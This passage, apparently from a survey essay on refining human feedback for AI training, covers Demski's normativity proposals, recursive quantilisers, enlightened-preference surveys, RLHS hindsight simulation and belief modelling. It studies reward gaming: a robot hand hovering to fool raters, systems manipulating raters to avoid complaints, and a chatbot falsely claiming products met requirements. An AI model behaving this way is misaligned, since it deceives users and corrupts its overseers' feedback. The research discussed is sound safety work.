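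Steiner concedes that his view is self-referential and finds this acceptable. That is reasonable up to a point. He isn't trying to prove that a model of the founder is true, so he isn't assuming what he wants to prove. We also learn how our friends want to be understood by interpreting them in some way and noticing when they wince. But this process can't choose its own starting point. Steiner accepts that too, since a system has to begin with something, if only the idea that it should learn the values of humans and not those of evolution. The developer therefore chooses the starting model, and in a case like the one above, that choice settles the outcome. The developer could start the system from several quite different models and check whether the founder approves of the same results each time. Abram Demski, also an alignment researcher, would go further and have the system learn from feedback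 at every level at once, so that no level stays fixed.

### Whose meta-preferences are bad?

So far the founder's meta-preferences have been sensible. In a 2019 discussion with Armstrong, Wei Dai objected that a lot of people seem to have terrible meta-preferences. Others merely have different ones, which would lead them to different values, and if there are moral truths, these people can't all be right. Dai would worry less if the method were applied to a careful moral philosopher such as William MacAskill. But if MacAskill wants to work out his values by doing philosophy, a system that follows this wish must be able to do philosophy, and Dai didn't think anyone knew how to teach it that. Armstrong expected the system to come up with something MacAskill would find understandable but a bit ad hoc, and thought that was good enough.

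Armstrong replied to the main objection by saying that in such cases he would give more weight to the preferences and less to the meta-preferences. He was also working on how to handle meta-preferences that people hold confidently but in ignorance.

The reply needs a standard for identifying bad meta-preferences, and Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* shows how hard that is to supply. Huck has grown up believing that it is a sin to help a slave escape, but he grows fond of Jim, who is escaping slavery, as they travel down the Mississippi together. Huck wants to help Jim, is ashamed of wanting to, and wishes he were the sort of boy who would turn him in. Readers side with Huck's affection over his conscience, but Huck himself would count it as an improvement if he followed his conscience.

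When a preference conflicts with a meta-preference, Armstrong could let the stronger one win. This rule would not require the developer to make a moral judgement, and it would save Jim if Huck's affection were stronger. But fanatics hold their principles very strongly, so strength alone would protect some of the worst meta-preferences. It would also count against the founder's wish to hear hard truths, which is sensible but mild.

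He could instead discount meta-preferences that rest on false beliefs. His method already does this for ordinary preferences, and most people would accept the correction once they learnt the facts. This might well work for Huck, since much of what he had heard about slaves was false and the journey with Jim had given him reason to doubt it. But it gives no reason to discount the meta-preference of someone who knows all the relevant facts and still wishes he felt less pity.

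The remaining possibility is for developers to use their own moral views. Armstrong distinguishes the designers' meta-preferences from the person's, and asks designers to notice when they override the person. He thinks overriding people may be unavoidable because few of them have thought about how to combine their preferences. Dai went further in thinking that we would need "metaphilosophical paternalism" to avoid a terrible outcome if there are moral truths, or if some ways of settling moral questions are better than others. Somebody would then have to decide, on other people's behalf, how they should work out their values.

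Armstrong can't easily take this route while promising that a bigot's utility function will be bigoted. If the aim is to represent the bigot faithfully, his meta-preferences shouldn't get less weight just because outsiders find them terrible. In the comments on *Synthesising divergent preferences*, Armstrong says he is convinced that nobody has true values, and that we have no principled way to choose between accounts of a person's values except by our own contradictory meta-preferences. The commenter he was answering agreed that this is our current situation but thought philosophy might still make progress.

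The disagreement may rarely matter to a developer who wants to correct ratings of business advice. The founder's meta-preferences mainly affect her, and if he thinks one is foolish, he can tell her why and let her decide. It matters much more when the person giving the feedback wants to become harsher towards other people. The developer may then be right to refuse, but he will be applying his own standard.

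## Can a system learn from feedback how feedback should be read?

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski proposes that a system should treat instructions about how to read feedback as further feedback, which people can correct in turn. He doesn't want the developer to fix permanently how much weight the founder's words get relative to her clicks. *Normativity* is his word for correct behaviour, roughly what people mean by "should". He sees the work as groundwork for Armstrong's synthesis, though he acknowledges that Armstrong may disagree.

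His main example is how children learn a language. They hear speech full of slips, the adults who correct them make mistakes too, and the grammar rules that adults can state have exceptions. Almost every child still learns to tell slips from correct usage, and some end up writing better than their teachers. Jérémy, Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, who reviewed the agenda in 2021, object that language has no single standard of correctness, since journalism and fiction treat facts differently. The founder may likewise have one standard for advice about money and another for wedding speeches, so a system would have to learn where each applies.

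### Feedback about feedback

Suppose the founder has compared a flattering reply with a candid one ten times and chosen the flattering one seven times. Ordinary RLHF collects such labels once and trains on them repeatedly. Lambert lists this as a problem in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* because preferences change with time and context.

Now let her comment on her own ratings. She says that praise swayed five of her seven votes for flattery. She then adds a rule that such remarks should count only if she made them the next day or later, because she is hard on herself in the evenings. Two of the five remarks pass this test. Later still, she decides that the rule is too strict about money, where she spots her mistakes quickly. That brings back two more remarks. If the system drops each vote that a valid remark disowns, the Bradley–Terry formula gives these scores:

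| What the system takes into account | Votes left (flattery–candour) | Score gap in favour of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Her ratings | 7–3 | 0.85 |
| Also her remarks about them | 2–3 | −0.41 |
| Also her rule about remarks | 5–3 | 0.51 |
| Also her judgement on the rule | 3–3 | 0 |

Her ten clicks are the same in every row. Demski wants the system to allow for mistakes in all four kinds of feedback and to let people say how sure they are. Suppose the system thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain vote was a lapse, and the founder says she is 90% sure it was. The system could adopt her 90%. Or it could treat her remark as evidence strong enough to, say, multiply the odds by nine, which would raise them from 1:4 to 9:4, a probability of about 69%. The second method is easier for her, because she needn't work out what the system should believe once it has considered everything else.

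Neither method helps if the system misinterprets what she meant. People who call a reply "weird" may mean that it is unusual or that it is bad, and "I don't understand" is sometimes a polite way to disagree. Demski therefore wants feedback to stay *reinterpretable*, so that the system can revise its interpretation of old ratings and remarks as it learns more about the person, such as whether her ratings are less reliable just before lunch.

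A commenter suggested treating all feedback as messages from someone trying to be understood. If the founder had wanted blunt replies, she would probably have said "be blunt", so "hard truths" may refer to the content rather than the tone. Demski liked the idea but worried that building it in would permanently tie the system to one theory of communication.

### Why no level can be the last

The same worry applies to any rule that a developer puts beyond correction. He could define good advice himself, but he doesn't know how to, and a system that optimises hard for his definition will find its gaps. He could have the system learn what good advice is from ratings, but then he must specify how to read ratings, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that people's behaviour can't determine the right way to read them. If the system learns how to read ratings from the founder's remarks, he must specify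 how to read remarks. Demski thinks each step gains something but leaves a new version of the original problem one level up.

In the founder's case, suppose the developer makes her next-day rule permanent. The system then keeps a gap of 0.51, even though she has since changed her mind about the rule. A system that aims for high scores would also benefit if she never thought about its flattery again, because she would then make no remarks that could lower its score.

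More ratings won't necessarily expose this. The system could adopt the theory that the founder's values are whatever her feedback indicates. This theory fits all her ratings, including those she gives after the system has manipulated her, and it implies that manipulation does no harm. The system can reject the theory only if somebody is able to tell it that this is the wrong way to understand her.

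If no level can be fixed, the levels seem to have no end. The founder gave judgements at four levels and might run out of opinions at five or six. Demski explains in *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* (2021) why the higher levels, left without feedback, would be a problem. If the system has no idea how to read the founder's fourth-level judgement, it can't learn much from it about the third level, and the uncertainty spreads down to her ratings.

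His solution is to have a single learner handle all the levels and apply what it learns at one to the others. The lesson that praise distorts her judgement came from her ratings, but it also bears on her remarks if the assistant had just complimented her honesty, and on her rule about remarks if the assistant had called her unusually self-aware. A preference for simple explanations is also useful at nearly every level, though it isn't enough by itself.

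Demski expects some of this sharing to happen automatically, because a neural network that answers questions at many levels uses some of the same internal features for all of them. The system can also infer that people probably endorse the ways of reasoning they habitually use. That inference is sometimes wrong, as it would be for the smoker who asked his friend to hide his cigarettes, so the system would also have to learn when not to rely on it.

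### Judging how the system reached an answer

Suppose the assistant gives the founder the candid reply she wanted, but only because it has learned that worried customers keep chatting. She would still object, but ratings of replies can't express this kind of objection. Demski calls it *process-level feedback* because it concerns how the system reached its answer.

Getting a system to learn a general lesson from such objections is hard. Suppose it has four equally likely theories of how to advise her, two of which would have it exploit her worries. A trainer notices one of these two and deletes it. In a standard Bayesian calculation, the probability of each remaining theory rises from 25% to about 33%, including the exploitative one he missed, even though he wanted the system to become warier of exploitation.

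He could add a second component that learns from his deletions to recognise bad theories. But if people can't correct that component, it may learn, for instance, that exploitation is acceptable as long as it is hard to spot. Demski therefore wants people to be able to give feedback on the whole process, including the parts that handle feedback.

A commenter thought this might not be so difficult. The system could log its thoughts, and a component could read the log and modify the system, occasionally including itself. Demski agreed that the problem might not take years to solve, but said it was unclear how the updating should work. The system's trust in a theory could depend on what that theory implies about which theories to trust, and one new observation could change all of these judgements at once. He also considered it unrealistic to expect useful process-level feedback from people without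 powerful tools for inspecting what the system is thinking. In *Complete Feedback* (2024), he returned to the idea that trainers should be able to correct every part of a system's reasoning, and described it as only a weak form of safety.

### Recursive quantilisers

Demski sketched a formal construction to show that his requirements could in principle be met together. It uses a *quantiliser*, a procedure that draws options from a source that rarely produces disastrous ones and ranks them with a scoring rule. It then chooses at random from the top fraction q of them, rather than always picking the one with the highest score.

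Suppose one in every thousand replies that a careful human adviser might write would be disastrous. Take a thousand such replies, rank them with a reward model and choose at random from the best hundred. Even if the disastrous reply is among that hundred, the chance of choosing it is only 1 in 100. In general, if c is the probability of disaster in the original source, then

risk ≤ c / q,

which here is 0.001/0.1, or 1%. A system that always took the top reply would have no such protection if the reward model happened to rank the disastrous one first.

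In *Recursive Quantilizers II* (2020), the options are no longer replies but whole question-answering systems. One can ask such a system which reply the founder should get, how to score other systems, or which range of systems is safe to choose from. The construction works in rounds:

1. People supply a first scoring rule and a first range of candidate systems. The scoring rule takes all their feedback so far fairly literally. Quantilising gives a collection of better systems.
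2. Two systems are drawn independently from that collection. One provides a new scoring rule and the other a new range of candidates, and the procedure quantilises again. No system scores itself.
3. The rounds continue until another one would make no difference.

The end point resembles Christiano's J = R[J], since further reconsideration changes nothing. But in Christiano's version a person makes the decision at every step, while Demski's systems can change the method of deliberation itself, starting from what people have taught them about good reasoning. In the founder's case, the first scoring rule might rely mostly on her clicks. Systems that also understand her remarks could then produce better scoring rules, which would be used to reinterpret the same clicks in later rounds.

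Demski wanted the system to be free to reinterpret feedback completely but never able to ignore it, so a literal reading always governs the first round. If a system starts to dismiss complaints, people can add examples of this as bad behaviour and rerun the process from the start, so that such systems fail in the first round. An earlier version lacked this protection, so harmful systems in the initial collection could choose innocent-looking successors with hidden flaws and then disappear, leaving nothing in the final collection for people to object to.

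But repetition undermines the guarantee that made quantilisers attractive. If each round draws its candidates from the previous round's results, the upper limit on the risk rises from 1% after the first round to 10% after the second and 100% after the third, which guarantees nothing. One suggestion in the comments is to require each round to halve the chance of disaster. If the first round carries a 1% risk, the total can then never exceed 2% (1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + …). However, the systems have to estimate the risk themselves, and a single bad estimate could compromise every later round.

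The construction doesn't guarantee a good end point either. Demski warned that "there'll be lots of crazy fixed points", and many sets of values may be equally self-consistent. If the early systems understand people well enough, each round should improve on the last. But a poor scoring rule in one round produces poor systems in the next, and nothing guarantees that later rounds will correct the problem. Demski came to suspect that quantilisers were the wrong place to start.

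### Do people know enough to advise on method?

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who reviewed both posts for his *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that people could give good feedback at high levels. When they think abstractly about method, they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. For example, the founder may sincerely endorse her next-day rule but forget that some leases have to be signed the same night.

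Demski agreed that this was a significant barrier, but said the system only has to be able to accept feedback at every level, not actually receive it. Shah then asked whether he would be content with five levels if people's feedback turned out to be useless from the sixth level up. Demski said it would depend on why. If people merely can't keep that many levels in mind, the system should reason as if it had the feedback they would give with a better working memory, provided they regard people with better memories as better reasoners. This is itself an idealising procedure, and it relies on extrapolation where there is least feedback to check it against.

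Other readers questioned whether advice about method carries over from one case to another. One hoped that higher levels might have fewer ideas to learn and so be easier. The reply was that there may only seem to be fewer, because people are worse at telling similar theories apart when the theories are that abstract.

Shah also thought a fixed way of reading feedback might be good enough, such as the usual assumption that people mostly pick what they prefer. Demski objected that this assumption goes wrong whenever mistakes outnumber good choices. The founder's votes may be such a case, since seven of the ten favour flattery. Shah replied that a trained system can acquire a subtler understanding than the rule used to train it. He expected any fixed reading to fail eventually, but preferred to notice and repair failures as systems improve. Demski worried that developers might misjudge how capable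 a system had become and notice too late.

Shah's approach seems more practical for ratings of business advice, because a developer can ask the founder about the few remarks that matter and then retrain the model. Demski's argument is stronger for systems that people can no longer easily correct.

Shah and Demski never settled a dispute about the starting point. Shah argued that if early feedback determines how the system reads everything later, bad early feedback could lock in a bad reading, but if the order makes no difference, he didn't see how the reading could improve. Demski answered that developers could ideally restart training with all the feedback whenever they added more, with each run beginning from the literal reading and refining it. Whatever the founder happened to say first would then have no extra influence. But the developer still writes the first scoring rule, which can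 determine the outcome just as the starting model could in Steiner's proposal. Jérémy, Shimi and Collman made a similar point about any process that judges itself.

Demski's posts contain no experiments, but parts of the idea could be tested without recursive quantilisers. Researchers could ask people to comment on their old ratings of business advice and write rules for when those comments should count. They could then train one reward model on the old ratings, comments and rules, and another on the old ratings plus as many new ones as people can give in the time the comments and rules took. If the lessons carry over to other subjects, the first model should also do better at rating wedding speeches, as judged by the raters when they look at the disputed cases again.

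## Can a more considered judgement be predicted from the one a person gave?

Reconsidering a disputed rating takes time, and developers collect far more ratings than people could reconsider. Asking the founder once and then predicting what she would say if she thought about it properly would be much quicker. Christiano wanted his prediction algorithm to do this for any question. Other researchers have tried it on a smaller scale, with surveys, timed quizzes and simulated shopping. A developer who trains on such predictions needs a way to tell when they are wrong. Under the proposal to idealise feedback, the founder would also have to accept the changes the predictions make to her ratings.

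### What people would think if they knew more

Political scientists have long tried to work out how people would vote if they knew more about politics. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels describes his 1996 study of US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992, which compared voters' actual choices with the choices they would have made if "fully informed". *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (Althaus, 1998) applied the same idea to opinions about policy and found that surveys often misrepresent a society's mix of views because people know little about politics and some groups know much less than others. Researchers call the views people would hold if they were better informed *enlightened preferences*.

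The method compares people who are similar except in how much they know. Interviewers record each person's opinion, along with traits such as age, income and religion, and give them a short test, for instance on who holds which office. Researchers then fit an equation such as

log-odds of holding the opinion = a + bK + cX + dKX.

K is the person's test score, from 0 to 1, and X is a trait. With several traits, each has its own c and d. If P is the probability of holding the opinion, the log-odds are ln(P/(1 − P)), so they work like the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. The last term lets knowledge matter more for some kinds of people than for others. To estimate someone's enlightened preference, researchers set K to 1, keep the person's traits unchanged and calculate the new probability.

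Suppose a developer surveys shop owners about the flattering and the candid reply and tests their knowledge of business finance. X is 1 for first-time owners and 0 for everyone else, and the fitted equation is

log-odds of choosing flattery = 0.75 − 1.2K + 0.5X − 0.9KX.

The founder is a first-time owner who scores 0.2 on the test. Her log-odds are 0.83, so her predicted chance of choosing flattery is 70%. With K = 1, the log-odds fall to −0.85 and the chance to 30%. An experienced owner with the same score would go from 62% to 39%. The developer now has a correction for every owner in the survey without any of them having had to learn anything.

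In real surveys the shifts are usually smaller. Ahlstrom-Vij (2022), in *The case for modelled democracy*, cites figures from a 2003 book by Althaus. Full information changed an individual's predicted opinion by 12.8 percentage points on average, but changed overall support for a policy by only 6.5 points, because people moved in both directions. The informed public was less conservative on social and environmental questions and more conservative on the proper limits of government. Ahlstrom-Vij also used a British survey of 2,194 people that included six knowledge questions. When he set everyone's knowledge to the maximum, support for staying in the European Union rose from 49.4% to 54.5%, a shift large enough to have reversed the result of the 2016 referendum.

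But well-informed people may differ from others in ways the survey didn't measure. Suppose the reply people choose depends on how thick-skinned they are, and not on their knowledge of finance. Thick-skinned owners choose flattery 25% of the time and thin-skinned ones 75%. If thick-skinned people also tend to study their accounts, they might make up 90% of the first-time owners with top scores but only 10% of those who score like the founder. The top scorers then choose flattery 30% of the time (0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75%) and the founder's group 70%, the same figures as before. The equation would attribute the whole difference to knowledge, so the developer would replace the founder's preference with that of a thicker-skinned person, even though a course in finance wouldn't change her choice at all.

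Ahlstrom-Vij could add thick skin to the traits his model holds fixed, but it isn't obvious that he should. He points out that if the model holds no traits fixed, it assigns everyone the same average effect, which tells us little about any one person. If it holds all of a person's attitudes fixed, information can't change anything. He would keep party and religion fixed but leave out authoritarian dispositions, since knowing more might affect how these develop or whether people act on them. Similarly, knowing more about business might make the founder less sensitive to criticism, and a model that held her sensitivity fixed would miss this. The choice of traits therefore partly determines who the informed founder is. It is a normative assumption of the sort Armstrong and Mindermann described, though it looks technical.

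The test raises a similar problem. Knowing the name of a foreign leader seldom helps anyone choose a policy. Ahlstrom-Vij replies that people who know such things usually know much else about politics. This is plausible, but the more a test score correlates with other differences between people, the harder it is to tell which difference changed the opinion. The equation is also least reliable for groups with few well-informed members. If hardly any first-time owners score close to 1, the founder's 30% depends mostly on the shape of the equation.

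A better test is to inform some people and see whether their opinions change as predicted. Sturgis (2003), in *Knowledge and collective preferences*, came close to this by comparing the regression method with deliberative polling, in which a sample of the public receives balanced information and discusses it before giving an opinion again. Applied to the same respondents, the two methods gave broadly similar estimates. The overall shifts were mostly modest with both methods, but substantial on a sizeable minority of issues.

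This is encouraging, because the two methods have different weaknesses. But correct totals don't guarantee correct predictions about individuals. Suppose 40 people out of 100 support a policy, and after deliberation 20 opponents become supporters and 5 supporters become opponents. Support is now 55. A model that predicted only that 15 other opponents would become supporters would also give a total of 55, but it would be wrong about 40 people. This may not matter to a developer who wants one reward model for everybody, but it matters to the founder if the system adjusts her ratings. Althaus also doubts that deliberative polls are the right standard, since a weekend of discussion can't give people the habits of thought that come with years of following politics. If he is right, the regression and the poll estimate different idealised judgements, and we shouldn't expect them always to agree.

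The survey method does not check whether respondents accept the opinions it assigns to them. Ahlstrom-Vij suggests that a country could count these modelled votes instead of the real ones, which he thinks would deal with public ignorance without taking the vote away from anyone. He describes the idea as radical and incomplete. A voter who chose Leave and learned that the model had counted her as probably for Remain would have good reason to object that nobody had asked whether she accepted that view.

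### Predicting second thoughts

A prediction about what someone will think in four minutes' time is easier to check. For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected about 25,000 probability judgements from more than 800 people. One task used Fermi problems, which require a rough calculation. For example, participants judged whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They had 15 seconds to give a probability, another 60 to revise it and another 180 to settle on a final answer, all without looking anything up. In the other task, they judged whether statements by US politicians and journalists were true. They could search the web, and the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

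Ought, a research organisation, ran the project with Evans and others at Oxford, and its *Predicting Slow Judgments* explains the purpose. If a careful judgement takes five hours, collecting enough of them to train a system is impractical. Quick judgements are easier to collect, so a system might learn from many of them and a few slow ones. Ought also wanted the system to detect when its predictions were unreliable, so that it could ask a person instead.

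Evans and colleagues tried several collaborative filtering methods, which are used to recommend films or music by comparing people's ratings. They also tried a regression that pooled everyone's answers to a question and ignored who had given them. The table shows the average squared error between some of the predictions and people's actual final answers. For example, predicting 0.5 for someone who answers 0.9 gives a squared error of 0.16.

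| Method | Fermi problems | Political statements |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.130 |
| Standard collaborative filtering (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.124 |
| Pool everyone's answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Know the truth and predict that people will be certain of it | 0.216 | 0.242 |
| Know the truth and predict people's average confidence in it | 0.111 | 0.112 |

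The best method was off by about 31 percentage points on Fermi problems (the square root of 0.098), against 37 for always predicting 50%. On political statements it beat that baseline by only two points. Because it ignored who was answering, it predicted what people in general, rather than a particular person, would think after a few minutes. Evans and colleagues couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of their participants were equally good at Fermi problems, so the data may have contained few individual differences to learn.

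Predicting that people would end up certain of the truth was worse than predicting 50% every time. A few minutes' thought often leaves people unsure and sometimes leaves them wrong, so a developer can't assume that the founder would give the correct answer if she thought harder. The correct answer may still be the right thing to train on.

The experiment provides only limited evidence on how well a person's considered judgement can be predicted from her own first answer. Evans and colleagues removed that first answer from the training data in 80% of the test cases, so the methods had to rely mainly on other answers. Their comparison also omits the simple method of repeating the first answer, which a developer who wants to correct ratings needs to beat. If the founder would keep her first choice 80% of the time, a model that predicts her considered choice correctly 75% of the time would make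 her ratings less accurate than leaving them alone.

One result does support using quick judgements to save money. When Evans and colleagues kept the final answers for only about 3% of the cases in the training data, the lowest error rose to 0.112 on Fermi problems and 0.127 on political statements. The methods still kept roughly two-thirds of their improvement over always predicting 50%. However, the same questions could appear in both training and testing, so this doesn't show that the methods would work on questions nobody had answered before.

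Evans and colleagues acknowledged that the quick and slow answers in their dataset were too alike, that each task had fewer than 2,500 questions, and that a choice among 20 probabilities conveys little about how a person thinks. They advised others to use tasks that reward more research and to collect more answers from each person. They had begun one such task, in which researchers judged how useful a paper would be for their own work, but too few people took part. That task would have been much closer to ordinary human feedback, because the right answer depends on the researcher.

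Evans and colleagues found it hard to train language models on so few questions without the models memorising them, but current models already know a great deal about subjects such as politics and whales. The last row of the table suggests that this knowledge would help with political statements, where knowing the truth and people's usual confidence in it gave the lowest error. The 2018 results are therefore a poor guide to what a developer could achieve now. The design is still good, because predictions could be checked against the participants' own slower answers. The participants were trying to be accurate, and their slower answers were more accurate on average, so most would presumably consider them an improvement.

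To adapt the design, a developer could ask several hundred shop owners to choose between replies after 30 seconds, then again after ten minutes with the accounts. The developer would train a model on most of the pairs of answers to predict the second from the first, and test it on the rest. The developer should also ask the owners which answer they stand by, since some may still trust their first one after working through the accounts.

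### What did she think she was rating?

The developer may be able to infer the founder's considered judgement from her first answer if he can work out what she believed when she gave it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to hover between the ball and the camera. People who watched the video sometimes thought the hand had grasped the ball, and approved. Ordinary training would reward the hovering, but if the viewers' beliefs were known, training could credit their approval to grasping, which is what they thought they saw. These are beliefs about what a system has just done, rather than the beliefs about what it can do that Dandekar and colleagues considered.

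To turn this into mathematics, Lang and Forré describe each piece of behaviour by a list of features that the person cares about. Write r₁, r₂ and so on for how much she values each feature, b₁, b₂ and so on for how strongly she believes each is present, and f₁, f₂ and so on for how strongly each really is present. Then

her rating = b₁r₁ + b₂r₂ + …

the real value to her = f₁r₁ + f₂r₂ + …

Suppose the founder cares about comfort and accuracy. She gives the flattering reply 8 out of 10 because she believes it is both comforting and accurate. She gives the candid reply 5 because she believes, correctly, that it is accurate but not comforting. The system infers from the candid reply's rating that accuracy is worth 5 points to her, so comfort must account for the other 3 points she gave the flattering reply. But the flattering reply is not accurate, so it is worth only 3 points to her. Correcting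 for her mistaken belief therefore turns the flattering reply's three-point lead into a two-point lead for the candid one.

This works even though she is wrong about one of the replies, as long as her beliefs vary enough for the system to build the real features of each reply by adding and subtracting the features she believed in when she gave her ratings. In this example, "comfort without accuracy" is "comfort and accuracy" minus "accuracy alone", so its value is 8 − 5 = 3. If she had believed that every reply was both comforting and accurate, the system could work out only that the two together are worth 8. Comfort might be worth 3 or 8, and more ratings of the same sort wouldn't help. Lang and Forré call the model of her beliefs *complete* when this ambiguity disappears.

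The main theory assumes that she can put a number on each reply. If she only compared the two replies, the system couldn't predict whether she would prefer the more candid one if she knew the truth. She believes they differ only in comfort, so the gap between them would show that comfort is worth 3 but not how much accuracy is worth to her. She would also have to compare replies that she believes differ in accuracy.

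The system also has to know her beliefs, and her ratings may not reveal them. Suppose she didn't believe the flattery but enjoyed it anyway. Then comfort alone is worth 8 to her, accuracy is still worth 5, and her original ratings were right. Both explanations fit her two ratings, but they lead to opposite conclusions about which reply to give her. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, with beliefs in place of the planner.

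Here, at least, the developer can test the two explanations. He writes a third reply that is as comforting as the first but tells her plainly that it leaves out the losses. She should rate it about 3 if she had mistaken flattery for an honest assessment, and about 8 if she had seen through the flattery. He can also ask her whether she thought the first reply was an honest assessment, then tell her what was missing and let her rate it again. Lang and Forré's work is theoretical, so no rater has tried this with their model. But raters should find the correction relatively easy to accept, because it changes only the description of what they were valuing and leaves their values alone. Sobel defended idealisation on much the same grounds.

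Nobody can list all the features that a real person cares about. Lang and Forré therefore allow the system to use a different list, provided it can translate that list into hers in a way that fits her beliefs. A system that separately tracked praise, warmth and omitted facts might capture what she means by comfort without having the concept. Lang and Forré suggest that developers could take such a list from the internal features of large AI models. A longer list is more likely to cover what she cares about, but it usually also takes more varied ratings to work out how much she values each feature.

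### Judging advice by its simulated consequences

If the founder's mistake was about the future, the developer could show her a possible future before she rates the advice. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose this in *RLHS* and call it reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. The person reads the system's reply and decides what to do. A language model then simulates what happens next, and somebody judges the reply only after the simulation.

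Their argument depends on whose expectations go into the rating. Suppose the founder values a successful shop at +10, a failed one at −10 and no shop at 0. The flattering reply persuades her to open the shop and convinces her that she has a 70% chance of success. When she rates the reply straight away, she expects 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. The candid reply would have led her to drop the plan, which is worth 0, so the flattering reply gets the higher rating. But if a simulator that hasn't read the conversation estimates her chance of success at 10%, opening the shop is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 10 = −8, and the candid reply is rated higher.

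Liang and colleagues call the first figure her *foresight value* and the second the *hindsight value*. Under ordinary RLHF, a system can raise its score by raising people's expectations. It can't do this with hindsight ratings, because the simulator predicts the outcome without seeing what the system told her. This holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, though its ratings can then still be wrong. If it wrongly put her chance of success at 60%, opening the shop would seem to be worth 2, and the flattering answer would again be rated higher.

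To test the idea, Liang and colleagues trained small language models as advisers on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping task, a simulated customer could buy one of three products or leave, and only the adviser could see the products' features. A larger language model played the customer, simulated the outcome and chose the better of two conversations, so no people took part in the training. For each task, the larger model provided 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation.

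Liang and colleagues scored leaving without a purchase as 0 and a purchase that failed to meet the customer's requirement as −1. A purchase that met the requirement scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the judge rated conversations immediately, the shopping chatbot's ratings kept rising during training while the customers' real benefit fell below zero. When a chatbot was trained with hindsight, both ratings and benefit rose. In one example, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, and none on offer had it. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings claimed that two did, while the one trained with hindsight admitted that none did.

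They then had 200 people each use one of two shopping chatbots, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot preset questions and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and then those who had bought something learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchase. Returns were the measure of regret.

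| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same first ratings, so a developer who used only those would have no reason to prefer the honest one and might even choose the other. When the same people rated the chatbots again, the ratings differed clearly. Of the evidence on predicted judgements in this section, this comes closest to confirmation by the people concerned, because they changed their own ratings and many returned the goods.

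It confirms something fairly narrow, though. Participants worked from a requirement the researchers gave them, so there was little room for disagreement about what counted as a good purchase. They also learned a fact about the product, such as its resolution, which is far easier to predict than how a shop will fare over two years. And they judged the finished chatbots, not the simulated judgements used in training. To check those, a developer would need to compare them with what real customers say afterwards.

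Liang and colleagues also tested whether the honesty carried over to other subjects. On a trustworthiness benchmark, the share of sycophantic answers changed little, from 68.5% before the shopping training to 70.0% after training with immediate feedback and 66.7% after training with hindsight. Hindsight had a clearer benefit on questions that tend to elicit made-up answers, where average accuracy was 44% before training, 43% with immediate feedback and 50% with hindsight.

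Luck makes business advice hard to judge by its results, a problem that a shopping task mostly avoids. Suppose a risky plan gives the founder a 60% chance of gaining 1 and a 40% chance of losing 10. On average it loses 3.4, so advice to drop the plan is better. But if she sees one simulated outcome at a time and picks whichever advice turned out better, she will prefer the risky advice in 60% of the comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on her choices will give it the higher score. To avoid this, she would have to see many outcomes together, or say how much better one result was than another.

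Using hindsight also means choosing a date for the judgement. The founder may curse the candid reply after a week, be grateful for it after a year and later wish she had taken the risk. The formula assumes that her preferences stay the same, so it doesn't determine which judgement to use if they change. She could choose the date herself in advance. To check the simulation, the developer could record its forecast of events and predicted rating for each of a few hundred real founders, then ask them on the chosen date what happened and how they rate the reply. This is slow, but he needs to do it only for a sample, and it tests the forecast of events separately from the forecast of the founders' opinions.

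### Simulating a public debate

Some questions about how an assistant should behave shouldn't be left to one user. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave two examples in a personal post, *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (Leike, 2023): whether an assistant should refuse to tell a racist joke, and what it should say about abortion. He expected later systems to face weightier decisions, such as which drugs are safe enough to approve. He proposed using language models to simulate public deliberation, and presented this as a step, feasible in the medium term, towards coherent extrapolated volition.

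Developers could record groups of ordinary citizens discussing questions of value, train a model on the recordings, and have it simulate a discussion of a new question. The outcome would guide the assistant. This is more appealing than the survey method because the simulated citizens can raise arguments and answer each other, whereas the survey method's equation only adjusts a score. The model could also handle thousands of questions that no real assembly would have time for.

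Somebody still has to choose the simulation's participants, background material and speaking order, any of which might affect the outcome. Simulated citizens might also agree too easily. The language models that Wu tested usually changed their choice when the experimenter urged them to reconsider. Participants who gave way like that would soon reach a consensus, but it might have little to do with what people would conclude. A developer could check for this by running the same debate several times with a different speaker going first.

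A developer can test fairly directly whether the simulation predicts real deliberation. The developer would give the model the opinions people held before a deliberative poll and the material they were about to read, and have it predict each person's opinion afterwards. The poll should take place after the model's training has finished, since otherwise the published result might be in its training data. The model's predictions should also be more accurate than two simple baselines, the assumption that nobody changes their mind and the regression that Sturgis compared with a real poll.

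Even if a simulation passed this test, the person whose views it predicted would not have heard the arguments, so she may reject the conclusion even when the model is right about what she would have thought. After a real debate, such as a weekend spent arguing about abortion, a citizen can say whether she now thinks differently and whether she is glad of it. The developer could show people the simulated debate and ask for their opinions, but some of them will probably side with the speaker who lost.

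## Can people be helped to give judgements they stand by?

Developers could help real people judge better and train on what they say afterwards, instead of simulating a debate and predicting what people would conclude. People can then accept or reject the new judgement themselves. But help can also push them towards an answer, and if a rater copies an assistant's verdict, the developer learns nothing about her own judgement.

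### Checking facts with an assistant

The effect of help is easiest to measure when a question has a known answer. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people recruited online judge whether 1,918 individual sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A separate group of high-quality raters had supplied the reference answers.

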